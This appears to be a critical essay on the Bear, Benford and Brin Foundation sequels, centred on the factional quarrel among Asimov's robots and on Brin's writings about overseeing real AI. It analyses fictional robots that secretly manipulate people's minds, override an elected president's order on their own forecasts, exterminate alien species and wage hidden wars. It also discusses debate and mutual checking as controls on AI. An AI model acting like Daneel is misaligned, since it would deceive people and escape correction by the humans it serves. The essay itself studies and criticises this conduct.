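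According to TV Tropes, brain fever also leaves people open to Daneel's mental powers. Seldon never caught it as a child, so Daneel can't read his mind. This doesn't fit easily with Bear's novel, where Daneel has made Seldon unable to speak of him.

None of these accounts reveals who made either illness, or whether anyone did. Verkisto takes the fever and the satellites together as a sign that the robots were willing to experiment with thought control. Brin's opening chapters don't mention a human disease but may contain a hint. In the ornamental garden, Seldon works out that a virus or parasite must be eating the lichen. He assumes the gardener put it there, and that the garden needs the destruction to stay healthy. If Brin meant the garden as a picture of the galaxy, somebody may have released the human disease on purpose too.

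The robots can't have started every chaos period, because one of Earth's produced Daneel's kind. They could have made brain fever later. The illness dulls clever children and opens their minds to Daneel, which suits him suspiciously well but doesn't prove that robots made it. The Spacers, who wanted Earth weak, also had a motive to spread a disease there.

Reviewers disagree about whether the disease was a good idea. Jenkins strongly praises the three writers for it because it explains why technology advanced so little in twenty thousand years. His only regret is that they did not allude to Asimov's story "Hostess", in which human beings carry a parasite without knowing it. Olson agrees that the slow progress needs explaining, since the Empire seems almost backward compared with Susan Calvin's Earth. But he calls the disease probably the weakest link in the trilogy and thinks the writers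 should have ignored the problem. Sauve, in *Foundation’s Triumph, David Brin*, dismisses the disease as "a nonsensical plague".

The disease is hard to defend as biology, but it improves the quarrel between the robots because it suggests that people fail at freedom for a reason that might be curable. Jenkins sees this as the novel's hope. If people can overcome the virus, they can "break through" to a more advanced state and still be individuals.

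### A doctor with an untreated patient

If chaos is a real and contagious disease, Daneel has a good excuse for much of what he does. Chaos from the world of Madder Loss nearly spread through the galaxy. Sealing off such a world and keeping its neighbors calm would be harsh, but doctors have taken harsh measures in epidemics.

But a doctor should also tell the patient the diagnosis and look for a cure. Daneel has had thousands of years, and none of the reviewers mentions an attempt to find one. People can't look for a cure because they don't know they are ill. The search would also need inventive biologists, and the fever, the satellites and the Empire's social orders all make them scarce. A Giskardian could reply that any society clever enough to cure chaos would already be in danger of catching it. This is a real difficulty for humans, but robots can't catch the disease and could do the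 laboratory work. Daneel prefers to treat it with Galaxia, which would stop the outbreaks by making people no longer separate from one another.

Alternatively, Daneel's remedies may cause much of the trouble. A boy kept in a crib until he is twenty will fall when he first tries to walk, but the fall doesn't prove that he needed the crib. The Empire's people have had almost no practice at living with new inventions or open disagreement. When a planet without a satellite begins to change, its people have to learn to live with both within a few years, with nobody to learn from and a hostile Empire around them.

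The Empire's interference also makes the evidence unreliable. Suppose one renaissance in twenty would become a stable free society after fifty years, but the authorities close every one down after ten. Their records would then show only failures, just as they would if all twenty had been doomed. Brin's opening chapters don't establish how much the Empire contributed to the collapse of Sark or Madder Loss. The rise in outbreaks doesn't settle the matter either, because a doctor might interpret it as an epidemic becoming resistant to treatment, while Brin sees it as people growing up.

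Outside the novels, Brin is far more worried about rulers than about freedom. In his 2023 essay on Asimov and Marx, he argues that pyramids of privilege dominated 99 percent of human societies for at least six thousand years. He calls them "attractor states", which societies tend to slide back into, and blames narrow aristocracies for a long history of bad government. Because Daneel's robots have no children, they escape part of this criticism. But the essay is a useful reminder that free societies should be compared with the poor record of actual rulers.

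### An experiment Daneel could run

Daneel could test which explanation is right. He could switch off the satellites over a hundred calm planets chosen at random, leave them on over a hundred similar ones, keep imperial troops away from both groups, and wait several generations. If chaos is simply a disease, the planets without satellites should keep having outbreaks and collapsing, however much experience their people gain. If the trouble is dependence, the early years might be violent, but later generations should manage better.

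A hundred planets are only 0.0004 percent of the inhabited worlds, but billions of people might live on them, and none would have agreed to the risk. Daneel could avoid most of this objection by studying planets that never had satellites and keeping the Empire from interfering with them. He could also compare people who caught brain fever with people who escaped it, including Seldon, if TV Tropes is right. Seldon is brilliantly inventive and has spent his life defending order, which is encouraging but weak evidence because he is only one person.

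Only the robots can do most of this. They know about the satellites, they remember Earth, and they destroyed the archives that Seldon might have consulted. Even his knowledge of Earth's chaos periods comes from a book that Daneel chose to give him. The exception is the soil map that Antic, a minor official, compiled as a hobby from evidence nobody had thought to hide.

Carey doesn't think the robots' judgment deserves this much trust, because Daneel looks for the safest path rather than the best. Suppose he must choose between a calm Empire that will certainly survive and a free galaxy with a 99 percent chance of flourishing and a one percent chance of ruin. Many people would choose the free galaxy. A robot whose highest law covers only harm would tend to choose the Empire, unless it counted the lost flourishing as a harm.

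Carey's criticism would be weaker if every free world were certain to collapse, because the safest path might then also be the best. Daneel could test whether they would, but his law gives him a reason not to, since the experiment might harm a hundred planets and he already has a plan that he thinks is safe.

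## Can a law about humanity restrain the robots who interpret it?

Nobody but Daneel decides what the Zeroth Law requires, so he can treat it as a reason not to test his own plan. Brin regarded this as a weakness in all the Laws. In the discussion that Bear and colleagues published, he called the Three Laws "lousy for controlling robots once they become smart enough to be lawyers", because such robots will interpret them any way they want. Benford told the same audience that the Three Laws had always raised the question of whether they were necessary and sufficient to control robots.

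Comparing the robots to lawyers is a little unfair, because a lawyer looks for the reading that suits a client, while Daneel sincerely wants to obey his Laws. But he still has to decide what "humanity" and "harm" mean, and both are very hard to define.

### What the words leave open

Seldon's nurse, Kers Kantun, is a Valmoril. In Brin's opening chapters, this branch of humanity has lived apart for so long that its people can have children with anyone else only if the sperm and eggs are first treated with enzymes. Daneel trusts Kers to look after Seldon, so he presumably counts the Valmoril as human, but the Solarians taught their robots a much narrower definition. The Joan sim considers herself an authentic woman, and Dors tells her that she is contraband. A robot must also decide whether humanity includes people not yet born, and whether humanity would still exist after everyone had merged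 into Galaxia.

"Harm" is no easier to interpret. Bear explains the Zeroth Law as permission to harm a human for the good of "a greater number of humans, or humanity as a whole". These are two different laws. A robot could kill one man to save two under the first but not under the second, because the loss of two people would hardly harm humanity. Bear also imagines a robot with a quantum brain that must kill somebody in one branch of history so that humanity will survive in all the others, but nobody in that branch could check its reasoning.

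The ranking of the Laws makes the vagueness worse. *Re-Discovering Adam Smith* (Brin, 2018) compares Asimov's Laws to Russian nesting dolls, each inside the one above it. The First Law, the outermost of the original three, is fairly definite because most people can recognize an injury. The Zeroth Law is the vaguest, yet it sits outside all of them. Once a robot has stretched it to cover a case, the clearer laws inside can't restrain the robot.

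Human laws are full of vague words too, but the official who applies a law doesn't usually have the last word on what it means. Opposing lawyers argue about it, a judge rules, and a legislature can rewrite the law if it dislikes the result. Daneel interprets the Zeroth Law himself, acts on his interpretation and then decides whether the action did any good. After suppressing a renaissance, he can conclude that he saved the planet if it stays calm, or that he acted too late if it collapses.

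Giskard's death shows that the law can restrain a robot, but the law stopped him only after the poisoning of Earth had begun, and only because he doubted his own judgment. A more confident robot would have survived. Psychohistory gives robots that confidence, so it protects them from dying as Giskard did even if their forecasts are wrong.

### An elected leader gives an order

In this hypothetical case, the outcome depends heavily on how a robot reads its Laws. A planet of 400 million people is ten years into a burst of invention. Its elected president discovers that a robot has been secretly calming the planet's scientists and spoiling their experiments, and she orders it to stop. The robot predicts that if it obeys, the planet will probably collapse within twenty years and 40 million people will die.

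A Calvinian begins with the president's order, which it must follow unless obeying would let somebody come to harm. It must therefore decide whether a forecast counts as knowing that people will be hurt. If it doesn't, the robot obeys, though it can still tell the president what it expects and stay to pull people out of burning buildings if the riots come. If the forecast does count, the inaction clause outranks her order and the robot must keep calming people. The First Law robots who want an open dictatorship would probably take this view, though they would have told her about it first. The Calvinian must also ask whether calming people without their knowledge already injures them. If so, the First Law gives it a reason to stop even before she orders it to.

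A Giskardian has to consider humanity as a whole. Brin puts the population of Asimov's galaxy at ten quadrillion, so this planet holds one person in twenty-five million. Forty million deaths would be horrible, but they wouldn't threaten the species. If the chaos can't spread, the Zeroth Law arguably doesn't apply, and the Giskardian faces the same choice as the Calvinian because the lower Laws still bind it.

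If the chaos might spread, the expected death toll is far higher. Suppose a galaxy-wide outbreak would kill one percent of humanity, or 100 trillion people, and the robot puts the chance of this at one in a thousand. The expected loss is 100 billion lives. A robot that reasoned only from expected deaths could justify killing all 400 million people on the planet to prevent it, and would give almost no weight to a few ruined experiments. Killing everyone would stop looking worthwhile only if the chance of a galactic outbreak were below one in 250,000. No outbreak on Seldon's chart has spread across the whole galaxy, and a couple of centuries of records aren't enough to tell whether the true chance is one in a hundred thousand or one in a million.

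The same law could also support the president. If the robot thinks a loss of freedom harms humanity, the Empire's long calm may be the worst harm in the galaxy, and her planet may show people how to escape it. The Giskardian should then obey her and perhaps help her. It can switch between the two answers just by redefining harm, with the same law and the same facts about the planet.

A robot like Lodovik has no law for ranking the order against the forecast. Since he thinks people should choose their own future, he would probably warn the president, offer his help and leave her scientists alone. He might be impressed that she was elected, because she has a much better right to speak for her planet than Trevize has to speak for the galaxy. But her voters can't accept a risk on behalf of their neighbors, so evidence that chaos would spread should also worry him. Another robot without laws might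 care only about the number of deaths and behave just like Daneel. The answer depends on the robot's values, which the president can't learn by asking which laws it has.

### The galaxy's earlier inhabitants

In the hypothetical case, every robot bound by laws must at least consider the planet's people, but the robots who went through the galaxy ahead of human settlers apparently gave its inhabitants no weight.

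Langford, in his Ansible review, traces the killing to the First Law and the need to protect humans from even potential harm, and he calls the result "a wave of multiple genocides". The Asimov Reviews page on *Foundation's Fear* describes Daneel as a leader of the campaign to destroy any potential rivals. The nature of the victims is less clear, but Kirkus Reviews mentions the destruction of a "machine-civilization", so some may have been closer to the robots than to the settlers. The machines that tilled the planets probably also did some of the killing, since much native life survives on the worlds they missed.

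The robots didn't need a loophole to do this. A robot deciding whether to spare an alien species would weigh the danger to humans against the harm to the aliens. If the aliens count for nothing, any danger justifies exterminating them, even a one in a billion chance that they will someday attack a colony. A human general might reason this way too, but he could be ashamed of it, while the robots were following their makers' instructions, which mentioned only human beings.

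If Langford is right about the First Law, the Calvinians can't put all the blame on the Zeroth. They could reasonably argue that a robot shouldn't kill to protect settlers who haven't set out yet from a danger it has only imagined. But a Calvinian who landed with the first colonists would still have to decide what to do if they met intelligent aliens, and its Laws would give it no reason to hesitate for the aliens' sake. The small sect with the Minus One Law, which protects all sentience, is the only robot group in the trilogy known to have a rule against killing the aliens.

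The campaign also put humans in danger. *Publishers Weekly*'s review of *Foundation's Fear* describes a "potentially catastrophic" computer virus that the surviving aliens planted. Brin recalled at the 1996 panel that the tik-toks almost caused Trantor to starve. Daneel had tried to make the galaxy safe by removing every possible enemy, but he gave the few survivors good reason to become enemies of humanity.

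Seldon bargained with the aliens. According to Asimov Reviews, they did more than the agreement required and even spared Daneel, which the reviewer found forced. In Brin's fourth chapter, Dors remembers that the deal to remove the sims from Trantor also sent away "a collection of ancient meme-creatures". These were evidently the same aliens, who thus lost their home for a second time.

Asimov had written about a similar escape in "Blind Alley" (1945). As Asimov Reviews summarizes it, the Galactic Empire discovers a nonhuman race and herds it onto a planet used as a zoo, a laboratory and a reservation. The captives are so unhappy that they are dying out, until their administrator finds a clever way to free them. Miller, the moderator of the 1996 panel, remembered imperial troopers wiping out the species, and Bear corrected him. Brin added that the administrator is a Gray who uses bureaucratic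 tools to get the aliens to the Magellanic Cloud, and he was eager to bring the story back into Asimov's main history.

The robots must have missed this race or let it live, if the trilogy's account of their campaign is right. The story is also awkward for Daneel, who believes that people like the administrator need a guardian. The administrator works for an Empire designed to produce dull and obedient officials, and he has no law in his brain about aliens, but he decides to help the miserable creatures in his care.

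### Wars between robots

The Laws protect robots from one another no more than they protected the aliens, since the First Law covers only human beings and the Third covers only a robot's own survival. In Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Giskard breaks no Law when he secretly destroys the mind of another robot, Jander, so that Amadiro can't learn from Jander how to build robots that look human.

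By the time of Brin's novel, according to Olson, groups of robots have fought one another in secret. The Laws can require such wars. A Giskardian who thinks a Calvinian plot endangers humanity must try to stop it. A Calvinian who sees Daneel tampering with someone's mind may have to stop him, since the First Law forbids robots to let a person be injured. The Third Law tells robots to protect themselves, but it ranks below the others and so would not excuse either side from fighting. Two groups of robots could therefore both obey the Laws and still fight until one was destroyed.

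A human might have been able to end the fighting. The Calvinians would have had a strong reason to obey an order to stop, and the Giskardians a somewhat weaker one. But the wars were secret, so nobody could give that order. This helps to explain why so many robots chase after Seldon, a human who knows about them. The Asimov Reviews page on Brin's novel says Seldon could settle their differences "or topple their enemies", and some of the robots may have been more interested in the second.

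### What the authors wrote about real machines

In his essay on Asimov's robots, Bear says that science fiction writers and robot designers now take the Three Laws for granted. He finds them almost self-evident as guidelines for any artificial servant with the power to do something important, such as a spaceship's computer, which may save or harm people in a way a thermostat can't. But he also thinks Daneel needs a conscience, which suggests that rules aren't enough, and he blames the disaster in *Frankenstein* on the scientist, who never gives his creature a moral education or takes responsibility for this new kind of "child".

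Brin raised the problem of definitions again when he considered laws for corporations. In the 2018 post with the nesting dolls, he discusses a proposal by Larry Hart, a reader of his blog. Its first law forbids corporations from doing a certain kind of harm to human beings, but leaves the kind unspecified. Brin replies that nobody could comply until someone specified how to measure the harm. He adds that anyone applying such laws to independent software would also have to define "humans", and he hopes they would do it broadly. He connects the subject to the trilogy, joking that he may be the world's expert on the Three Laws after working through their implications in *Foundation's Triumph*.

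In his 2023 essay on Asimov and Marx, he again likens Daneel's robots in *Foundation's Triumph* to eunuchs, and wonders whether Seldon's Paradox will last even longer under "AI-eunuch lords". He doesn't explain the phrase, but he evidently means rulers like Daneel, who might have no heirs to favor and still be impossible to remove.

Brin (2025), in *AI and consciousness*, argues that everyone is deluded to some degree, including AI systems, but that people can often see one another's delusions because they don't all share the same ones. Kings governed badly because they silenced the critics who could have corrected them. He expects advanced AIs to think too fast and too obscurely for humans to check, so he wants other AIs to do it. They would earn rewards for exposing one another's mistakes and for explaining to people the moral choices that people still have to make. Societies already control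 clever and predatory lawyers, he writes, by "siccing them onto each other". The post doesn't mention the novels, but it offers a remedy that his 1996 complaint lacked, because a robot clever enough to be a lawyer is much less dangerous if another such robot can challenge its arguments.

Brin complains in the post that nobody in artificial intelligence is discussing such methods. This is too harsh, because Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that AI systems could debate each other in front of a human judge.

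Brin returned to the novels in January 2026 in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*. Brin (2026) says that current plans for trustworthy AI remind him of the Three Laws, which he studied deeply for *Foundation's Triumph*, and that "there is no way that kind of thing will happen". AI companies train their models to follow written principles, but they can't build in a rule as firmly as Asimov's engineers built the Laws into a positronic brain. Brin would rather have many kinds of AI, varied enough to check one another and prevent any of them from becoming a monolith. He admits that future "AI lords" might decide that ruling from the top was for the best, and that their projections might even be right. He thinks they would then settle into ages of pointless control, knowing that mere humans had managed something harder.

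The trilogy itself contains a good objection to Brin's proposal. Daneel's robots and the Calvinians watch each other closely and know each other's faults, but humanity gains almost nothing from their rivalry because they all agree to keep people ignorant. Brin's proposal differs in that it requires AIs to explain themselves to people, and he wants their competition to be open and regulated. But he also concedes that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely, and someone would have to notice if they stopped competing.

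One of Brin's more practical suggestions would help with this. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he called for every AI agent to carry a unique digital license, so that people could hold it accountable as an individual, and for "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones. Brin (2026) adds in a note on his book *AIlien Minds* that an AI should earn the right to call itself "I" only after the most advanced AIs have criticized one another's worthiness. Licensing would have made it harder for Daneel to hide his identity, because one license would have connected Eto Demerzel and Chetter Hummin to the same robot.

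## Did the sequels correct Asimov or continue him?

Brin wants AI systems to expose one another's mistakes, and he thinks Asimov did much the same to himself for decades by repeatedly finding the flaw in his previous idea. In Brin's view, a sequel that finds the next flaw continues Asimov's work. The opposing view is that Asimov had settled on guidance and unity by the end of his life, and that the sequels overturned his answer. The quarrel between the robots is a good test of these views because Asimov never gave Daneel an organized opposition of other robots.

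### Brin's account of the argument

At the 1996 panel that Bear and colleagues published, Brin divided Asimov's thinking into four phases. In the first, Asimov treated vast populations as predictable and dismissed free will. Brin thought the idea would appeal to a bright, lonely young man who resented the sociable people around him, and he admitted he had been one. But disturbances were bound to upset the predictions eventually, and Asimov confronted this problem by inventing the Mule.

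The second phase is the Second Foundation, which rescues the Plan but leaves humanity under a permanent superior class. Brin thought this would hardly appeal to "a true-blue American like Dr. Asimov".

Robot guardians, the third phase, have no children to inherit their power, but they raised new puzzles. Brin asked why nobody had mentioned robots for fifteen thousand years when they had been so easy to make on primitive Earth. He also asked what had happened to other forms of life, what was preventing progress, and why ordinary citizens seemed so content and so stupid. Worst of all, the robot servants had become humanity's masters.

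Asimov's remedy was Galaxia, the fourth phase. Brin traced the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected human minds to converge. In a 2015 post, Brin added that Arthur C. Clarke had presented such a merger favorably in *Childhood's End*, while *Star Trek* portrayed it as a nightmare through the Borg.

Brin was sure Asimov would have dealt next with the loss of individuality. He wrote in 2015 that Asimov had left "several dozen delicious clues" to where he was going. Brin doesn't list them there, so the claim is hard to check.

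Brin follows much the same order in the first chapter of *Foundation's Triumph*, when Seldon imagines the trees jeering at his Plan.

### How well the account fits Asimov's career

Brin's sequence works better as logic than as an account of how Asimov developed the series. Asimov took the first two steps within a few years in the 1940s, and according to Reger, he wrote "The Mule" reluctantly, after the editor John W. Campbell insisted on a story in which psychohistory fails. Asimov also didn't invent the Second Foundation to deal with the Mule. Seldon already mentions a companion Foundation at the other end of the galaxy in his first recorded message to Terminus, although Asimov worked out its purpose only later.

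Brin says Asimov installed the robots, noticed that the servants had become masters, and then invented Galaxia as the remedy, but the last two steps are in the wrong order. Trevize chooses Galaxia in a 1982 novel, three years before Asimov published the Zeroth Law and four years before Trevize finds Daneel on the Moon. In the 1982 novel, the people of Gaia do credit robots with helping to found their world, so Asimov may have had part of the scheme in mind. Olson's simpler version fits the dates better. In it, Asimov recognized the evil in the Second Foundation and invented Gaia as a superior alternative.

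Jenkins explains most of the same changes without any moral argument. He thinks psychohistory weakened the suspense because readers always knew the Foundation would win. The Mule restored the suspense, and the Second Foundation removed it again by defeating him. Gaia was strong enough to threaten both Foundations, but too strong to be threatened itself. Jenkins therefore sees Gaia less as Asimov's philosophy than as a way to move the story forward. He points out that Asimov had made a similar shared mind repellent in an earlier story, "Green Patches". Asimov may have changed his mind, or he may have needed a menace in one story and a solution in the other.

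### Control, and books that answer books

Benford told the panel that "the central problem in both those series is control". The Three Laws are about controlling robots, and the Foundation stories are about controlling human history. Asimov could unite the two subjects by putting robots in control of history. As a teenager, Brin had thought the merger self-indulgent, but Benford, a physicist, defended it by arguing that a theory is better when it covers more.

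Benford also thought that conspiracies, Asimov's means of control, never work for long. When one goes wrong, a second is needed to fix it, so he joked that Brin should call his novel *Third Foundation*. He blamed this reliance on conspiracy on the influence of Marxism. Carl Freedman replied from the audience that Marxist theory rules out conspiracy as the driving force of history, because history happens without the knowledge of the people who think they are making it.

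The factions fit Benford's account very well. Calvinians and Giskardians disagree about what should control a robot, and their answers determine whether robots may control people. Asimov had also left room for this disagreement, since Giskard was less sure of the Zeroth Law than Daneel and died of his doubts. It is therefore a little odd that the robots named after him have no such doubts.

Benford also argued that science fiction is a continuing conversation among its writers and readers. James Blish and Joe Haldeman wrote novels in answer to Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and Stephen Baxter had just written an authorized sequel to H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Benford added that *Huckleberry Finn*, which many people consider the greatest American novel of the nineteenth century, is a sequel to a boys' book, *Tom Sawyer*. If he is right, a sequel can contradict an earlier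 book and still continue the conversation.

But Blish and Haldeman answered Heinlein in their own books while he was alive to reply, whereas the new Foundation writers answered Asimov after his death, in his universe and through his characters. A sociologist in the audience said he had been "a little bit appalled" by the project and told the three to write their own books. He also found psychohistory absurd, and compared Seldon's recordings to a time capsule from a scientist announcing that New York has just had a record snowfall on April 15, 2050. Bear agreed about the science. He said the three would keep the wonder and passion of the original while admitting that "even Isaac recognized that it creaked".

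### The case that the sequels reverse him

Reger gives the strongest evidence that the sequels reverse Asimov, though he doesn't discuss the sequels themselves. He follows Asimov's future from nations to regional governments, a world government, a galactic empire and finally Galaxia, with every breakup only a temporary setback. Asimov also wrote in a 1970 essay that humanity's problems had become planetary and needed planetary solutions. By 1975 he was disgusted with the United Nations because its members used it for their own national ambitions. Reger concludes that Asimov regarded unity, taken all the way to a single galactic mind, as the ultimate good for humanity.

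Reger also undermines one of Brin's examples. Brin cited *The Stars, Like Dust* (1951), which ends by exalting the United States Constitution, to show that Asimov sometimes put his faith in free individuals. Reger reports that Asimov added the ending at his editor's insistence and regretted it.

Mark Rosenfelder, who writes online as Zompist, also argues that none of the serious candidates to run the galaxy in Asimov's two novels about Trevize tries to maximize individual freedom. Each has "some group of beings that Knows Better", which doesn't ask its subjects what they want and suppresses them if they resist. He makes an exception for the people of Gaia, who share in governing themselves, but Gaia doesn't give the rest of the galaxy the same say.

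The robots' quarrel adds to this list of candidates, because a Calvinian who wants people to know their past and run their own lives offers something that nobody offers Trevize. In this respect, the sequels do more than add detail to Asimov's question, since they suggest that he, or Daneel, asked it unfairly.

Still, neither critic shows that Asimov had finished changing his mind. Zompist doubts that Asimov meant Gaia as his last word, and calls *Foundation's Triumph* the most Asimovian of the three sequels because it alternates breathless journeys with long, earnest discussions of galactic policy. According to Reger, the first Foundation goes from rational and heroic in Asimov's early stories to a warmongering villain in the late ones because Asimov had turned against empire as a form of unity. He might have turned against Galaxia too if he had lived longer.

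Asimov also imagined robots reasoning their way to a sinister conclusion. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), as Reger recounts, two robots decide that they are more rational than people and therefore better deserve the name "human" and the obedience that robots owe to humans. So Asimov wrote about robots who reinterpret their Laws in their own favor more than twenty years before Brin complained of robot lawyers.

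### What Trevize dislikes about his choice

The first chapter of Asimov's *Foundation and Earth* gives Brin his best support. Trevize keeps waking at night to ask himself why he chose Galaxia. He tells Dom, an old man who speaks for Gaia, that he doesn't want to be "a dispensable part" that a superorganism can do away with for the good of the whole. Dom says he is free to change his decision. Trevize longs to, but he refuses to do so merely because he dislikes it. He sets off for Earth to learn whether he was right.

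Trevize's complaint about Galaxia also applies to the Zeroth Law, under which a robot may sacrifice a person for humanity. Asimov had therefore stated the main Calvinian objection himself, ten years before Brin named the faction, and had given it to the character who makes the decision. Asimov also makes Gaia faintly oppressive. Its trees grow at regular intervals, as if in an orchard, and its human and animal populations drift gently around an optimum. Trevize reflects that he no longer fits into either the chaos of the Foundation or the orderliness of Gaia.

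The Publishers Weekly review of *Foundation & Earth* describes the rest of the novel as a book-long debate about man's fate between Trevize and Bliss, a young woman who is part of Gaia. In their io9 conversation *Home again, home again, in so many ways*, the critics Josh Wimmer and Alasdair Wilkins disagree about which character Asimov favors. Wilkins thinks Bliss is there to prove that Gaia is better than individuality. Wimmer notices that she makes some foolish decisions so that Trevize can score points against her, and takes this as a sign of Asimov's own discomfort. On the abandoned planet Aurora, for example, she mocks Trevize for bringing weapons, one of which then saves the party from wild dogs.

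But the worst place they visit is Solaria, a world of extreme individualists. It has only 1,200 people, each alone on an enormous estate. One of them, Bander, calls the visitors half-humans and means to kill them. The Solarians are waiting for everyone else to die out so that each of them can have a planet. Bliss compares the place to a cancer, and Wimmer finds it hard to disagree. Solaria makes individuality harder to defend, if Asimov was preparing to defend it.

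The ending also gives Brin limited support. After giving his argument about invaders from another galaxy, Trevize remarks that the enemy isn't already here, feels a "twinge of trouble", and fails to notice the brooding eyes of Fallom, a Solarian child. Daneel's brain is failing, and he plans to merge it with Fallom's so that he can live long enough to complete Galaxia. Readers can reasonably expect something to go wrong, but neither an alien attack on Galaxia nor a Solarian's corruption of its guardian would show that people ought to remain individuals. Wilkins thinks Asimov had left himself no good way to continue the story, and points out that he set his last two Foundation novels more than five hundred years earlier.

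Asimov's own chapter headings offer a better clue. They quote an encyclopedia whose late date, which Brin used for Seldon's wager, is hard to reconcile with Trevize's expectation that Galaxia will need only "a few more centuries". Asimov may never have noticed the difficulty, but he supplied Brin's most hopeful evidence for individuality.

The sequels continue Asimov's questions but reject his last answer. Trevize's unease justifies reopening the matter, but it doesn't show that Asimov would have sided with the Calvinians or invented them.

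### What reviewers made of the robots' quarrel

Olson, who called the schisms brilliant, is the warmest about the factions. He also prefers Brin's novel to Asimov's own later Foundation books.

Jenkins says he will love Brin's novel forever for finding a way for Gaia not to be mankind's future. He admits that Brin undoes much of two of Asimov's novels, but calls the result "very Asimovian" because Brin overcomes one compelling idea with another and puts his faith in talented individuals. The robots have little to do with his praise, and he had trouble telling their factions apart. Carey mentions the Calvinians only among Seldon's pursuers, but she comes closer than Jenkins to calling the novel a correction, because she judges Daneel to be wrong.

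Zompist reports that Brin assigns the extermination of the aliens, one of the ugliest things robots had done, to factions other than Daneel's, and calls this "a bit of a copout". Jenkins, in his review of Benford's novel, had described Daneel as a leader of that campaign. If both reviewers are right, Brin kept the event but moved the blame away from Daneel. The three writers' rule allowed the change as long as Daneel's guilt had been only a character's opinion. The change makes Daneel easier to forgive, which weakens the novel's case against him.

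The trade reviews say less about the quarrel. Kirkus Reviews lists "wars among robots" as one of Daneel's many problems and complains that Brin seems to pursue complication for its own sake. It is undecided about whether the trilogy was a wonderful idea or "a sterile retrospective rewrite", but the reviewer hadn't seen Bear's volume, where the factions first appear. Publishers Weekly is hostile. It calls Brin's conclusion "preachy, gelatinous" and finds the human characters as bland as robots, but it doesn't mention that the robots disagree with one another.

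Don Webb, in *David Brin's Foundation's Triumph* (2003), grants that Brin struggles hard with the gap between morality and the Three Laws, but thinks he only restates the problem. His main complaint is about Daneel's endless manipulation. In Asimov's *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), an accident throws a retired tailor named Joseph Schwartz from twentieth-century Chicago into the far future, where he saves Earth's enemies from a plague. Webb says Brin rewrites this adventure so that Schwartz becomes Daneel's unwitting puppet. Jenkins enjoyed Brin's many allusions to Asimov's work, but this example supports Webb, because it turns a story about what an ordinary man could do into another part of the robots' plan. Asimov's version better supports the idea that people can govern themselves.

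Reviewers of Benford's volume had asked whether it was faithful to Asimov even before the factions appeared. Kirkus Reviews called it a "curious blend of reinventions and retrospective criticism". Publishers Weekly liked it but wondered whether writers of such caliber would remove so much of Asimov from the Foundation that it would no longer be his. Alberto Mingardi, writing in 1998 for the libertarian newsletter *Prometheus*, found Benford's psychohistory less statist than Asimov's but still considered the novel a logical consequence of Asimov's books.

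Brin's page for the novel quotes praise from *The New Yorker*, which said the three books add up to "a deeply affectionate work of literary deconstruction". The line probably comes from Oliver Morton's essay of May 17, 1999. According to a summary on the book-review site Brothers Judd, Morton credits Asimov with science fiction's idea of the galactic empire and contrasts the Foundation's enormous size with the speed of *Star Wars*. The summary doesn't mention the robots. The quoted phrase does suit their treatment in the trilogy, whose writers examine the assumptions behind Asimov's guardians but are reluctant to condemn Daneel.

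### What the estate's approval proves

Brin's page also quotes Asimov's widow, Janet, as saying "I liked Foundation's Triumph a lot!" She knew her husband's mind better than any reviewer did, and her approval makes it harder to call the novel an insult to him. But she supported the project, the quote appears in an advertisement, and she doesn't say in it whether she thought he would have divided the robots or given up Galaxia.

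The writers had the estate's permission, but that doesn't show that they were following Asimov's plan. Asimov approved the outline of Allen's *Caliban*, but he had been dead for three years when Bear, Benford and Brin signed their contract. Brin appeals to clues in the published novels rather than to any outline or notes. Bear told the panel he didn't think Asimov would have objected, though Asimov would probably have wanted to look over their shoulders and make suggestions.

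Sauve gives the estate's approval no weight. He thinks nobody wanted another Foundation trilogy more than the estate did, and he compares the new ideas to spoilers and nitro boosters on a Model T Ford. He asks why anyone should expect to repair a series that Asimov kept patching until his death and couldn't fix. This is a fair warning about the plot, which has to accommodate many repairs, but it is less convincing about the robots' quarrel. Asimov's difficulty was partly that everyone powerful in his late novels agreed that humanity needed a guardian. Later writers could add disagreement on that point without being better novelists than he was.

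SF Encyclopedia's entry on the Foundation series lists the trilogy under "Sequels by Other Hands" and notes that some critics think merging the robots with the Foundation harmed both series. It also lists Donald Kingsbury's unauthorized *Psychohistorical Crisis* (2001), which Zompist considers the best psychohistory story since Asimov's original trilogy. Kingsbury leaves out the robots, except for a joke about an ancient machine called "Danny-Boy".

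Kingsbury takes up the secret rule of the Second Foundation, the problem that Brin thinks drove Asimov to robots. In his novel, the psychohistorians still govern the galaxy in the year 2722 of the Foundation Era. They justify their monopoly by saying that psychohistory can't predict people who know psychohistory. The hero, Eron Osa, invents mathematics that can. Half a century later, high schools teach it, and no one needs to keep the future secret from ordinary people anymore.
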